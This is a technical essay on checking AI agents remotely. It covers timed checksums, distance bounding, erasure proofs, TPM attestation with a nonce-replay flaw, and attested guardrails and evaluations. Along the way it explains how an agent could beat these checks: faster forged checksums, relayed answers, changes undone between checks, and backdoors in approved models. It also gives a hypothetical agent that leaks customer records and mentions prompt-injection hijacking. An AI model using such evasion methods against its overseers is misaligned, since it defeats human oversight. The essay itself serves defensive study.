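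AI systems have since become good at searching for faster code. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, which assembles short programs from individual processor instructions, found sorting routines that ran up to 70% faster on very short lists than those in a widely used software library. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster on average. Unlike those routines, a good checksum loop is designed to leave no time to spare, so it should have much less room for improvement. But an agent would need a much smaller speedup to fake the result, and models have become considerably better at programming since then.

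Only the nonce is new in each challenge, so an agent that knew the checksum code could also spend weeks looking for ways to speed it up before a challenge that lasts a twentieth of a second. The overseer can run the same search with the same tools and shorten the deadline with each speedup it finds. But it has to find nearly all of them, and it cannot tell when it has. A deadline that was safe when the overseer set it may become unsafe when a better model comes out, even if nobody has changed the system.

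### Objections and replies

Researchers were arguing about timed memory checks by 2004, the year SWATT appeared. Kennell and Jamieson had earlier proposed a "genuinity test", which mixes details of the processor's internal state into the checksum so that a machine imitating the processor would be too slow. Shankar, Chew and Tygar published attacks on it. Kennell and Jamieson replied in *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests* (2004) that the critics had run their attack on a different type of processor from the one the test was made for, and had left out much of the internal state the test was supposed to include.

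Kennell and Jamieson's reply also relied on an assumption about time that no longer looks safe. The genuinity test uses newly generated code each time, so an attacker has to analyse the code after the clock starts. They argued that this would take far too long and that the critics had left that time out. New code is a real improvement on a fixed function because it rules out weeks of preparation. But the time needed depends on who is doing the analysis, and an estimate from 2004 is no guide to how fast current software could do it.

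Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) raised the most serious objection. They showed on commercially available sensors that compromised devices could pass several existing schemes, including SWATT, and argued that the weaknesses would be difficult to fix. Because their attacks ran on real hardware, they are harder to dismiss than hypothetical ones. The attacks do not prove that every possible scheme fails, but they show that capable designers had published schemes whose timing assumptions did not hold. The researchers broke these schemes without help from AI.

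Later researchers tried to make the approach more dependable. *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-Based Attestation Scheme*, by Li, Hu and colleagues, offers a systematic way to analyse such designs, which had proved easy to get wrong. Surminski presents a version for devices that must keep up with real-time work during the check. These are useful for cheap devices that have no security chip, but most AI agents run on very different machines. Pioneer requires the verifier to know the exact processor, clock speed and memory delay of a single-processor computer. A server that runs a large model has many processors, and the overseer may be renting it from someone else.

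### Relayed answers

A machine may also be able to pass a timed check by relaying an answer that a different machine computed. Without a key, a checksum doesn't identify the machine that computed it. Seshadri and colleagues rule out relaying by assuming that the PC can communicate only with the verifier while Pioneer runs. They suggest connecting the two with a cable, or setting up the local network so that the PC's messages can reach only the verifier. In their review *Remote Attestation*, Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020) count this isolation among the strong assumptions that software-based schemes often rely on.

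A deadline does not reliably rule out help from another machine. A helper whose processor is 10% faster than the one the verifier expects would finish Pioneer's 49-millisecond calculation about 4.5 milliseconds early, which is enough time for a signal in optical fibre to travel to a place more than 400 kilometres away and back. An agent that needs the internet for its work always has such helpers within reach, so an overseer would have to disconnect it for every timed checksum.

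Surminski addresses the missing identification with SCAtt-man, which lets a person near the device observe the attestation. This suits a gadget in someone's home better than a server in a locked data centre. Sasaki and colleagues' design instead uses keys held in hardware, which prevent relaying as long as they stay secret.

### Distance bounding

*Distance bounding* limits how far away a helper can be. The verifier sends a random bit and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a responder that replies after time *t* is at a distance of at most

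$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where *c* now stands for the speed of light. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply after one microsecond puts the responder within 150 metres.

Someone further away could send the reply before the challenge arrives, but would have to guess it. If each correct reply is one bit that depends on the verifier's random bit, a guess is right half the time. The verifier therefore repeats the exchange many times in quick succession. The chance of guessing all twenty replies in twenty rounds is 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million.

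An agent cannot make the signal travel faster or the random bits easier to predict, however capable it is. A slow response only makes the responder look further away than it is, so delays cause false alarms, not false passes. An attacker could still look for a bug in the verifier's timer or steal the responder's key, and a capable agent may be good at both. But it could not improve on the limit itself, as a forger can improve on Pioneer's checksum code.

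The method requires special hardware because ordinary network equipment is far too slow. Each nanosecond the responder takes to reply adds 15 centimetres to the measured bound, so the reply must require almost no computation. Pioneer's allowance of a quarter of a millisecond for network delay would by itself produce a bound of 37 kilometres, which is too wide to be much help in locating a server.

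A passed test proves that something able to give the right replies, usually something with access to a particular key, was within a certain distance at that moment. It doesn't prove that the responder was the machine running the agent, since a circle with a radius of 150 metres can contain a whole data centre. It also doesn't show what software the responder was running or whether the agent was misusing data such as customer records.

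### Proofs of secure erasure

The size of a device's memory is another limit that better programming cannot change. After researchers found weaknesses in software-based attestation, *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) proposed a different approach for cheap devices. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, rather than trying to find out what is already there, and then makes the device show that it still has the data. If it does, there is no room left for anything else, including malware.

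The argument is a matter of counting. Suppose the memory holds *n* bits, the verifier sends *n* random bits, and the device secretly keeps *k* bits of its old contents. It then has only *n* − *k* bits in which to record what it received. That many bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible messages, so the chance that the device can return the whole message correctly is at most

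$$\frac{2^{\,n-k}}{2^{\,n}} = 2^{-k}.$$

Keeping even 16 bytes (128 bits) would reduce any program's chance of success to 2<sup>−128</sup>, however capable its author. Compression doesn't help, because random data has no pattern to exploit.

Returning all the data would take a long time, so the verifier can accept a short fingerprint of it instead. The fingerprint has to depend on a value that the verifier reveals only after all the data has arrived. Otherwise the device could compute the fingerprint as the data came in and never store the data. Using a fingerprint makes the proof depend on the strength of the cryptography as well as on the counting argument.

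The verifier must also know how much memory the device has, and the device must have nowhere else to put the data. An undeclared memory chip or a connection to another computer would defeat the proof, so erasure needs the same isolation as Pioneer. This is manageable for a sensor with a few kilobytes of memory but harder for a server. Sending one terabyte over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second takes over 13 minutes, and the verifier would have to fill every disk and every other component that can store data, while the agent did no work.

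A successful proof shows that, at a particular time, the device's known memory contained the verifier's data and no longer held what was there before. Copies the agent had already made elsewhere would survive. The overseer can then install software from a clean copy, which removes malware and any changes the agent made to its own files. If the problem was in the model itself, reinstalling the same model brings the problem back.

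## How remote attestation works and when its evidence goes stale

Engineers devised timed checksums and proofs of erasure for machines without a security chip. On a machine that has one, an overseer can use *remote attestation*, in which protected hardware signs a measurement of the machine's software and sends it to a distant verifier. A forger then needs the chip's secret key, and a faster program doesn't help. But a genuine signature can cover old information, so the verifier must also determine the information's age.

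### Who vouches for what

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its customer database only while the agent's server passes attestation. RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, splits the work in such a scheme among five main roles:

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester (the prover) | Produces evidence about its own state | The agent's server |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | A checking service |
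| Relying party | Decides what to allow, given the result | The customer database |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | The software's publisher |

RFC 9334 is an informational document, not a formal internet standard. It defines a shared vocabulary for designers and leaves message formats and protocols to other documents. One organisation can fill several roles, and the database could do the verification itself.

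The verifier cannot inspect a chip at the other end of a network, so it relies on the endorser. It typically stores the manufacturer's public key and accepts any chip whose certificate the manufacturer signed, even if a stranger holds the device. A verifier can instead store the public keys of particular chips and accept only those. Birkholz and colleagues think this restriction is often important, because someone who physically holds a device has more ways to attack it. An overseer who knows which servers the agents run on can easily limit the verifier to those servers' chips.

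The verifier and the relying party also apply policies that administrators write. Anyone who can edit these policies or the reference values can get bad software approved without forging any evidence. An agent with administrator rights over its company's systems might well have that access unless someone has withheld it.

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the *background-check model*, the database forwards the server's evidence to the verifier and waits for the result. In the *passport model*, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the database, perhaps many times. Reusing the result saves work but lets the server present an old one, so the database also has to check the result's age.

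Birkholz and colleagues also describe an attestation-based watchdog, a timer in protected hardware that reboots the device if fresh results about its health stop arriving. The forced reboot frees devices from malware that blocks restarts to avoid an update. Unlike an ordinary heartbeat, this signal requires a verifier to judge the device's software.

### From nonce to verdict

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *RFC 9683*, set out an exchange for routers and other network equipment that contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A server with the same type of chip can follow the same steps:

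1. As the machine starts, each piece of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before launching it. It records the fingerprint in a log and also sends it to the chip, which adds it to a register.
2. Later, the verifier sends a nonce and asks for the contents of certain registers.
3. The chip signs a *quote*, a statement that combines the nonce with a digest of those registers.
4. The machine sends the quote and the log to the verifier.
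5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the nonce with the one it sent, recalculates the registers from the log, and compares the important log entries with the reference values. It also checks how much time has passed since it sent the nonce.

Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting a device that fails any of these checks. The time limit here is much looser than Pioneer's because it only has to keep out stale answers.

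The verifier must also establish which machine answered. The manufacturer issues one certificate for the device's identity and another for the key that signs quotes, and both carry the same serial number. A mismatch may mean the device is relaying another machine's answer.

### How a register records the start-up sequence

The chip's registers are called *platform configuration registers*, or PCRs. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record start-up. It can only *extend* them, which means that the chip joins the old value to a new measurement and replaces the register's contents with a hash of the two:

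$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

For a machine that starts its firmware, then a bootloader, then the kernel at the core of its operating system, the final value is

$$H(H(H(0 \,\|\, \text{firmware}) \,\|\, \text{bootloader}) \,\|\, \text{kernel}).$$

A toy hash shows the effect. It multiplies the old value by 3, adds the next component's fingerprint, and keeps the last two digits. In this example, the fingerprints are 12 for the firmware, 47 for the bootloader and 85 for the kernel.

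| Start-up sequence | After one component | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 47, 85 (approved) | 12 | 83 | 34 |
| 12, 48, 85 (altered bootloader) | 12 | 84 | 37 |
| 12, 85, 47 (bootloader and kernel swapped) | 12 | 21 | 10 |

Changing a component changes every value from that point on. Reordering the components also changes the result, because each measurement is then combined with a different previous value.

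The toy hash is easy to cheat because a kernel with fingerprint 82, loaded after the altered bootloader, would bring the register back to 34. With a real hash such as SHA-256, the only known way to find such a fingerprint is by guessing, which would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

Each piece of software is recorded before it runs, which protects the record from that software. An altered bootloader may send the chip a false fingerprint for the kernel, but the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's own fingerprint, and nothing can remove it without restarting the machine. A verifier that finds an unfamiliar entry should therefore also distrust every later entry. Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement, so this code is part of the root of trust, and if it is compromised, the whole record is in doubt.

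A single register may combine thousands of measurements, which is why the verifier needs the log. Early start-up runs in a fixed order, so the publisher can supply one correct final value and the verifier can skip the log when the register matches. Once the operating system is running, programs start in an unpredictable order and the final value differs each time, so the verifier has to replay the log through the formula and compare the result with the signed digest. The log needs no signature of its own because a missing or altered entry would change the result.

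### What the signature covers

According to broken-by-design.fr's *TPM2 Quote*, the signed part of a quote contains the name of the signing key, a block of data that the caller supplies, the chip's clock reading, counts of resets and restarts, a firmware version, the list of chosen registers, and a digest of their contents. The nonce goes in the caller's block.

The counts are useful because a restart clears the start-up registers, so a machine that ran altered software yesterday and approved software today would produce a quote showing only the approved software. A verifier that keeps the counts from the machine's previous quote can at least detect the restart and check whether it was planned.

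The chip must use the signing key only for quotes, as Fedorkow and colleagues require. Otherwise, software on the machine could compose a false quote and have the chip sign it. Even then, the signature covers only the measurements recorded in the registers. If the agent downloads a file and nothing measures it, the file has no effect on the quote.

The chip cannot check where the caller's data came from before copying it into the quote, so it treats a nonce the verifier sent last month the same as one sent a second ago. Only the verifier can detect an old nonce, by comparing the nonce in the quote with the one it has just issued. A quote from last month still has a valid signature and may have correct register values, so this comparison may be the only check it fails.

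### A verifier that skipped the comparison

In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) tested a verifier that lacked this comparison. Project Veraison is an open-source reference implementation of the verifier role in RFC 9334. Sokolov ran it on a single workstation, with a software-emulated TPM as the prover. An emulated TPM handles the same commands as a real one but does not protect its keys in hardware.

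The experiment used four registers, each holding one measurement: the firmware, the bootloader, the kernel, and the recorded outcome of one action by an agent. Sokolov gave the verifier the emulated chip's public key and the expected digest. The verifier returned "affirming" for a genuine quote. It returned "contraindicated" for a quote with a different outcome in the fourth register and for one with a single altered byte, but it returned "affirming" for a replayed quote.

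The verifier never checked the nonce in the quote. This fault was easy to overlook because the verifier issued a new nonce for each session and copied it from its own session records into the signed result. A reader could reasonably assume that the verifier had compared this nonce with the one in the quote.

Sokolov's fix changes one line of code to pass the quote's nonce to the component that applies policies, and adds a short policy rule that returns "contraindicated" if that nonce differs from the session's. The rule also has to convert between two text encodings. Without that step, about three-quarters of honest quotes would fail, because their nonces contain at least one character that the encodings represent differently. With the fix in place, byte-for-byte the same quote passed in its own session and failed in a later one.

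Sokolov also read the code for five of Veraison's schemes, each of which handles a different type of evidence. Veraison's framework supplies the nonce but leaves each scheme to check it. The three schemes for other hardware compared the nonces, but the two TPM schemes did not. Sokolov confirmed the missing check by experiment in only one of the TPM schemes.

Sokolov reported the problem to the project in June 2026. In July a contributor submitted a change that passes the nonce along and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the policy rule that makes the comparison.

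The finding also applies to real chips, because the fault is in the verifier's code and their quotes would go through the same code. Veraison's schemes are reference code, and Sokolov does not report that anyone exploited the gap in a live service. Still, a verifier that receives only evidence from honest machines will give correct results whether or not it checks the nonce. Operators can test whether theirs does by saving a quote and submitting it again later.

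### The age of a measurement

Because a matching nonce dates only the signature, Birkholz and colleagues give a rule for limiting the age of the measurements without synchronised clocks. Let *M* be the time of the measurement, *S* the time of signing, *N* the time when the verifier sent the nonce, and *V* the time of the verdict. The measurement's age at the verdict is

$$V - M = (V - S) + (S - M) < (V - N) + (S - M),$$

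because the chip cannot have signed the nonce before the verifier sent it. The verifier times *V* − *N* on its own clock, and the prover reports *S* − *M*. If the exchange takes two seconds on a server that started 30 days ago, the start-up measurements are 30 days and up to two seconds old. Faster exchanges reduce only the two seconds. The 30 days also depend on a report from the prover, so the verifier needs some reason to trust that report.

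Timestamps and *epoch identifiers* are alternatives to nonces. A signed timestamp requires a clock that the prover cannot alter, and many *trusted execution environments* (TEEs) contain no such clock. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area that runs code and can sign a statement of which code it loaded. With epoch identifiers, a central service regularly broadcasts a new value, and every prover includes the latest one in its evidence. The verifier then doesn't have to track a separate nonce for each prover, which would help an overseer with thousands of agents. But anyone who can delay the broadcasts can make a verifier accept old evidence as current, and Birkholz and colleagues note that protecting the messages from tampering does not prevent delay.

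### Time of check and time of use

A measurement shows the software's state only at the moment it is taken, so even a one-second-old measurement may be out of date. The software may change after the verifier checks it and before the relying party acts on the result, or it may change and change back between two checks. Security researchers call this the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. Banks and colleagues give nonces as the usual countermeasure. Nonces stop a prover from recording a good answer before the change and sending it afterwards, but they do not help the verifier detect a change that is undone before the next measurement.

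Suppose that someone alters an agent's software for 60 seconds and then restores it. The overseer checks at random moments that average one every 600 seconds, with each check independent of the last. The probability that at least one check falls within a window of *w* seconds, when the average gap is *μ*, is

$$P = 1 - e^{-w/\mu} = 1 - e^{-60/600} = 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The checks therefore miss the change about nine times in ten. An unbroken series of passed checks has a likelihood ratio of about 0.905 for a single change of this kind, so an overseer who began with a 1% suspicion of such a change would still have a suspicion of about 0.91%. If there were ten separate changes, the overseer would have a 63% chance of detecting at least one. To have a 95% chance of detecting a single change, the overseer would have to check every 20 seconds on average.

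Checks at exact ten-minute intervals would have a 10% chance of catching a 60-second change made at a random time, slightly better than randomly timed checks. But they could miss every change made by someone who knew the schedule, since 60 seconds fits easily between two checks. Random timing prevents this because the time since the last check doesn't help anyone predict when the next will come.

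The 9.5% figure also assumes that the measurement begins without warning. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, point out that an incoming request can give altered software the chance to remove the evidence. Random timing therefore helps little unless protected hardware starts the measurement.

Checking more often soon leaves a device too little time for other work. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues considered a small microcontroller that checks its own memory, and assumed that the fastest harmful change would take a million processor cycles from start to finish. One check of 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second. To be sure of catching every such change, the device would have to start a new check within a million cycles of finishing the last, which would leave it less than 22% of its time for useful work.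 Random intervals would not free up more time, because even the longest one would have to be shorter than the fastest change.

Attestation at start-up leaves a much wider gap. RFC 9683 aims to establish that a device's software was authentic when the device started. It includes records of programs that launch later, but excludes continuous checks of running software because these make the problem considerably larger.

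### A record of the last change

RATA, a design by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, covers the time between checks by having hardware record changes to program code. It is for cheap microcontrollers that hold program code and data in separate areas of memory and can run instructions only from the program area.

One version uses a clock that software cannot change. A small circuit monitors the signals that accompany every memory write. When anything writes to the program area, the circuit stores the current time in a reserved location. Software can read this location, but any attempt to write there resets the device. Attestation covers this location, so each authenticated answer includes the time of the last change. The verifier compares that time with the time of the last update it authorised.

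Restoring the original code doesn't hide a change, because the restoration is also a write and sets a new time. Reprogramming the device through a cable requires a restart, which the circuit also records. In the example, the next check would reveal the 60-second change with near certainty instead of 9.5% of the time, even if that check came ten days later instead of ten minutes. RATA detects changes but does not prevent them, so the harm might already be done by then.

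The other version uses the verifier's challenges instead of a clock. After a change, the circuit stores the first valid challenge to arrive in the reserved location and keeps it there until the next change. If that challenge arrived on Monday and later answers still contain it, nothing has changed since Monday's check. The verifier can tell which two checks a change fell between, but not exactly when it happened. The device must reject challenges that did not come from the verifier, and the verifier must never reuse one.

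De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved that both versions detect every change to the program area if the attestation scheme beneath them is secure. They also verified the circuits with a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach. The circuits added less than 5% to the processor's logic and registers, and they also make checks faster. If the code has not changed since the verifier last examined it, the device only has to authenticate the 32-byte record, which takes about a tenth as long as authenticating 4 kilobytes of code.

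The proof assumes that the attacker may control all the software on the device but cannot tamper with the hardware. Under these assumptions, a more capable attacker gains nothing, because no program can write to the memory without producing the signals that the circuit monitors.

The records can also show whether a whole group of devices was clean at the same time, which matters when malware could move between devices to avoid each check. Suppose the last authorised changes on three devices came at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40, and the verifier challenged them at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02. If all three answers are good, every device ran approved code between 9:40 and 10:00. In general, the shared period runs from the latest change to the earliest challenge. If the latest change came after the earliest challenge, the answers do not establish a shared period.

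RATA does not cover data. On a microcontroller this is acceptable for many purposes, because new code has to enter the program area before it can run. An AI agent on an ordinary server depends far more on data, including the numbers that make up its model, its instructions, its saved notes and the web pages it reads. Even a script that the agent writes for itself may be data to the program that runs it. Hardware could perhaps keep a similar record for the model's numbers, which seldom change while an agent is in use. That record would not help with the agent's working memory, which changes all the time for legitimate reasons, and it would not reveal a harmful decision, which an approved agent can make without any change to its code.

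### Control-flow attestation

*Control-flow attestation* provides evidence of what a program did while it ran. The device records the path the program took through its instructions, and the verifier compares it with the permitted paths. This can catch attacks that a fingerprint of the code would miss, in which corrupted data makes unaltered code run in the wrong order. Related designs produce a *proof of execution*, which shows that a particular piece of code ran and gave a particular output.

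Both methods still depend on attestation of the code. In several designs, extra instructions inside the program record the path, so the verifier first has to confirm that nobody has removed them. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues add that two programs can follow the same path and behave differently if their instructions differ. They found that combining RATA with existing designs for both methods greatly reduced the overhead of repeating the code check for every run.

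For an AI agent, the path reveals little about the model, because a language model performs much the same sequence of calculations whatever text it produces. The path through the surrounding program is more useful. It could show that the agent called a payment tool and that the program went through its approval step first, but not whether anyone had requested the payment.

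## What attestation shows about an AI agent's behaviour

Attestation can cover the AI agent running on a machine as well as the machine's start-up software. Engineers can measure an agent's weights (the numbers that make up its model), its program code and its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer), and have protected hardware sign the result. A valid signature identifies the agent precisely, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent behaves, because the same approved agent can behave well in one run and badly in the next.

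### Two runs with the same measurement

Suppose the agent with access to a customer database has weights with the fingerprint 12, a program with the fingerprint 47 and a system prompt with the fingerprint 85, so the toy hash used earlier gives a register value of 34. On Monday the agent handles refund requests as the company intended. On Tuesday it handles them just as well but also copies customer records to a stranger, because of a tendency it acquired in training and nobody has noticed.

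| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, program and prompt | 12, 47, 85 | 12, 47, 85 |
| Register value | 34 | 34 |
| Attestation | Valid | Valid |
| Conduct | Handles refunds | Handles refunds and copies records to a stranger |

Both attestations are true. The measurement *m* depends on three things, but the agent's conduct depends on two more:

$$m = H(\text{weights}, \text{program}, \text{prompt})$$
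$$\text{conduct} = f(\text{weights}, \text{program}, \text{prompt}, \text{inputs}, \text{random choices})$$

The random choices matter because language models usually pick each word partly by chance. If a designer added the inputs to the measurement, the two days would give different values. But the verifier would have no reference values to compare them with, since nobody can list in advance every input that leads to good conduct. The extra measurements would mostly help someone investigating the incident afterwards.

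Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call it a category error to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness. A trusted execution environment (TEE) guarantees that the loaded code is the code that runs, whatever the agent is trying to do. Their main example is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The hijacked agent still has valid credentials and the correct model hash. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, address the same problem for agents on supercomputers by monitoring what the agents do.

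An agent whose misbehaviour comes from its approved components is as likely to produce a valid attestation as a well-behaved agent, so the attestation has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that kind of misbehaviour. The earlier formula for repeated heartbeats applies here if *a* is the share of misbehaving agents that run exactly the approved components, rather than the share that could keep the signal going. Suppose that an overseer thinks 1% of agents misbehave, that *a* is 40%, and that attestation catches every altered component. One valid attestation lowers the probability that an agent is misbehaving from 1% to about 0.4%, and further attestations don't lower it any more.

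### What three recent systems measure

Several recent systems measure far more of an agent than its start-up software. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present Omega, which runs agents on rented servers without requiring trust in the operator. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) check agents that exchange requests between organisations. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) ties a record of each action to the state of the machine.

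| System | What it measures | Who takes the measurement | What a valid result excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Platform software, graphics processor, agent code, model, policies, user input and result | Protected hardware measures the base layer, which then measures the rest | A cloud operator who swapped a component or altered the result |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Model, selected tools and system prompt | Software on the agent's own machine | An unapproved model, tool or prompt, if that machine reports truthfully |
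| Action evidence packages | Start-up software, model and the outcome of one action | The machine's software records them and a TPM signs | A swapped model, a replayed quote or a later change to the outcome |

Omega measures its platform once and reuses that measurement, adding only what is new for each request. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while attesting a user's input and output took about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin to prove that a verified report means a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works, and their prototype did not yet include the hardware privilege levels meant to separate agents from the platform.

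Omega's design also assumes that a component, once validated, behaves according to its measurement. This assumption covers the case that matters for Tuesday's run. Bodea and colleagues list attestation as their defence against a backdoored model. Attestation can detect that someone has substituted a backdoored model for a clean one, but if the approved model already had the backdoor, its measurement would match.

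Omega does provide some evidence about the agent's behaviour through a separate policy checker, which the agent cannot tamper with. The checker examines every tool call and every message to another agent, and blocks those that the rules forbid. Since attestation covers the checker and the rules, a valid result also shows that forbidden actions did not go through, provided that the checker has no exploitable bugs. For example, a rule that the agent may email only listed addresses would stop it from emailing records to a stranger, even if it tried. The agent could still misuse an allowed action, for instance by sending a listed colleague records that the colleague should not see.

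Nguyen and Husain measured how much attestation adds to identity and certificate checks. They simulated a federation of organisations and ran each attack 75 times, using five models, five wordings and three repetitions of each combination. A panel of AI judges decided whether each attack had been stopped. The figures below compare the results with identity and certificate checks alone to the results with attestation added.

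| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone hides instructions in the agent's data | 52% | 52% |

The swapped model did its work normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the change. The gain for the replaced tool is less certain, because other figures in the results moved by 10 to 25 points for no apparent reason. Attestation made no difference against hidden instructions because the model, tools and prompt all still matched. The 52% came from models refusing the instructions on their own, at rates ranging from 0% for two models to 93% for another.

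The simulation's checks ran in the same process as the agents. In Nguyen and Husain's released software, the calling agent's machine signs a report of its own configuration, so a compromised machine could report the approved values. They suggest hardware-backed attestation as a remedy but have not built it. For now, their evidence is good for detecting unauthorised changes on a machine that reports truthfully, but it offers little protection against a dishonest operator.

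An agent's software keeps a record of what the agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was, but Sokolov points out that an investigator may suspect that same software. An *action evidence package* is a signed version of this record. Sokolov combines a hash of the outcome with the verifier's nonce, and a TPM signs a quote that covers both, along with a register that holds a measurement of the model.

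In Sokolov's experiment on an emulated TPM, the verifier accepted a fresh quote and rejected a changed model measurement, a replayed quote and a forged outcome presented with a valid quote. To catch a replay, a verifier must compare nonces, which Project Veraison's TPM schemes did not do. The experiment used an invented record and a placeholder for the model's fingerprint, so it shows that the binding works but not that anyone has yet measured a real model this way.

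Sokolov acknowledges that a package does not by itself prove that the recorded outcome is true. A designer could reduce this problem by taking the outcome from another party's record, such as a bank's receipt for a payment. To check whether the model gives the same answer when run again, an investigator would need a record of its random-number generator's state and an identical numerical set-up, because the order of parallel calculations can change the result.

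### Proof that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to one safety measure, the *guardrail*. This is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The developer of an online agent can advertise a guardrail but leave it switched off, and users have no way to tell.

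In their design, the developer starts a public program containing the guardrail inside a TEE, which measures it. The developer then loads the agent, which stays private and unmeasured, and the public program passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's measurement *m* together with a hash of the user's message *x* and the response *r*:

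$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(m,\; H(x, r))$$

The user computes the expected *m* from the published source code, recalculates the hash, and checks both against the signed values, without the developer having to reveal the agent.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Amazon's cloud. They simulated three kinds of tampering: changing a line in the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte in the attestation (100 trials) and the response (100 trials). Verification detected the tampering in every trial. The design should achieve this, since each change affects something the signature covers, and the result confirms that they implemented the checks correctly.

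Running the guardrails and generating responses took about 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE. Before filtering, a typical response to a message from one test set took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour, compared with about 1 cent for an ordinary server that could run the agent, because the TEE has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory.

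The content filter itself, Llama Guard 3, performed poorly. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages (its recall), and 59% of the messages it flagged were really unsafe (its precision). The usual combined score, F1, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56.$$

One safety filter let through 46% of unsafe messages and 89% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio for a message that passed is 0.46/0.89, or about 0.52. Proof that the filter approved a message therefore roughly halves the odds that it is unsafe. A second guardrail, which checked facts through web searches, did better, with an F1 score of 0.76 on false statements, where 1 is perfect.

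Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, because it establishes only that the filter ran. A published filter can make errors, and a malicious developer can test misleading answers against it. In their example, a financial news agent shows users a valid proof alongside false advice. They also warn that the unmeasured agent could bypass the guardrail if the surrounding program had a security flaw, and suggest limiting the developer's contribution to prompts that cannot run as code.

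Their experiment also relied on outside services for every model, including the one in the content filter. The attested code determines which service it contacts, but the attestation doesn't measure the model that service runs. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust those services.

### Why the proof is still worth having

An attested filter can still miss nearly half of what it should catch, so the value of the proof depends on the filter. A better filter, however, is of limited use without the proof. The next table assumes that half of the developers who advertise a filter don't run it. It gives the likelihood ratio for an answer that reaches the user, first for Llama Guard's measured error rates and then for a hypothetical filter with 1% error rates in both directions.

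| Filter | Without proof that it ran | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as measured | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Imaginary filter with 1% errors | 0.51 | 0.01 |

With proof, better filters can lower the ratio as far as their accuracy allows, but without it the ratio cannot fall below 0.5, because half of the developers let everything through. Similarly, test results and activity logs are evidence about an agent only if the agent in use is the one tested and nobody has altered the records.

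*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of swapped models in unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The researchers found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three services by comparing their answers with the known habits of particular models. Eleven (46%) failed, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

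Zhang and colleagues stress that such fingerprints are probabilistic and that a pass in one period doesn't show what the service does later. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a customer usually sees only the text of the answers and perhaps some word probabilities, while the provider knows what is running. Attestation can reduce this imbalance by measuring the weights directly, and a provider can attach a fresh result to every answer. Attestation doesn't improve a weak model's answers, but it can show that they came from the model the customer chose.

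### Attested evaluation results

An attested evaluation goes a step further by tying a test score to the exact model that earned it. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, the scheme works as follows:

1. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted material to a TEE. The owner sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. Neither has to reveal anything to the other.
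2. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, test program and questions to the score. It publishes this statement in a public log.
3. Later, a TEE that serves users loads a model and refuses to continue if its hash differs from the one in the log.
4. For each reply, this TEE signs a statement linking the model, the user's prompt, the reply and the score.

A valid result shows that the owner did not submit one model for testing and sell another, and did not edit the score. The test questions can also stay secret, which makes it harder for an owner to train a model on the answers.

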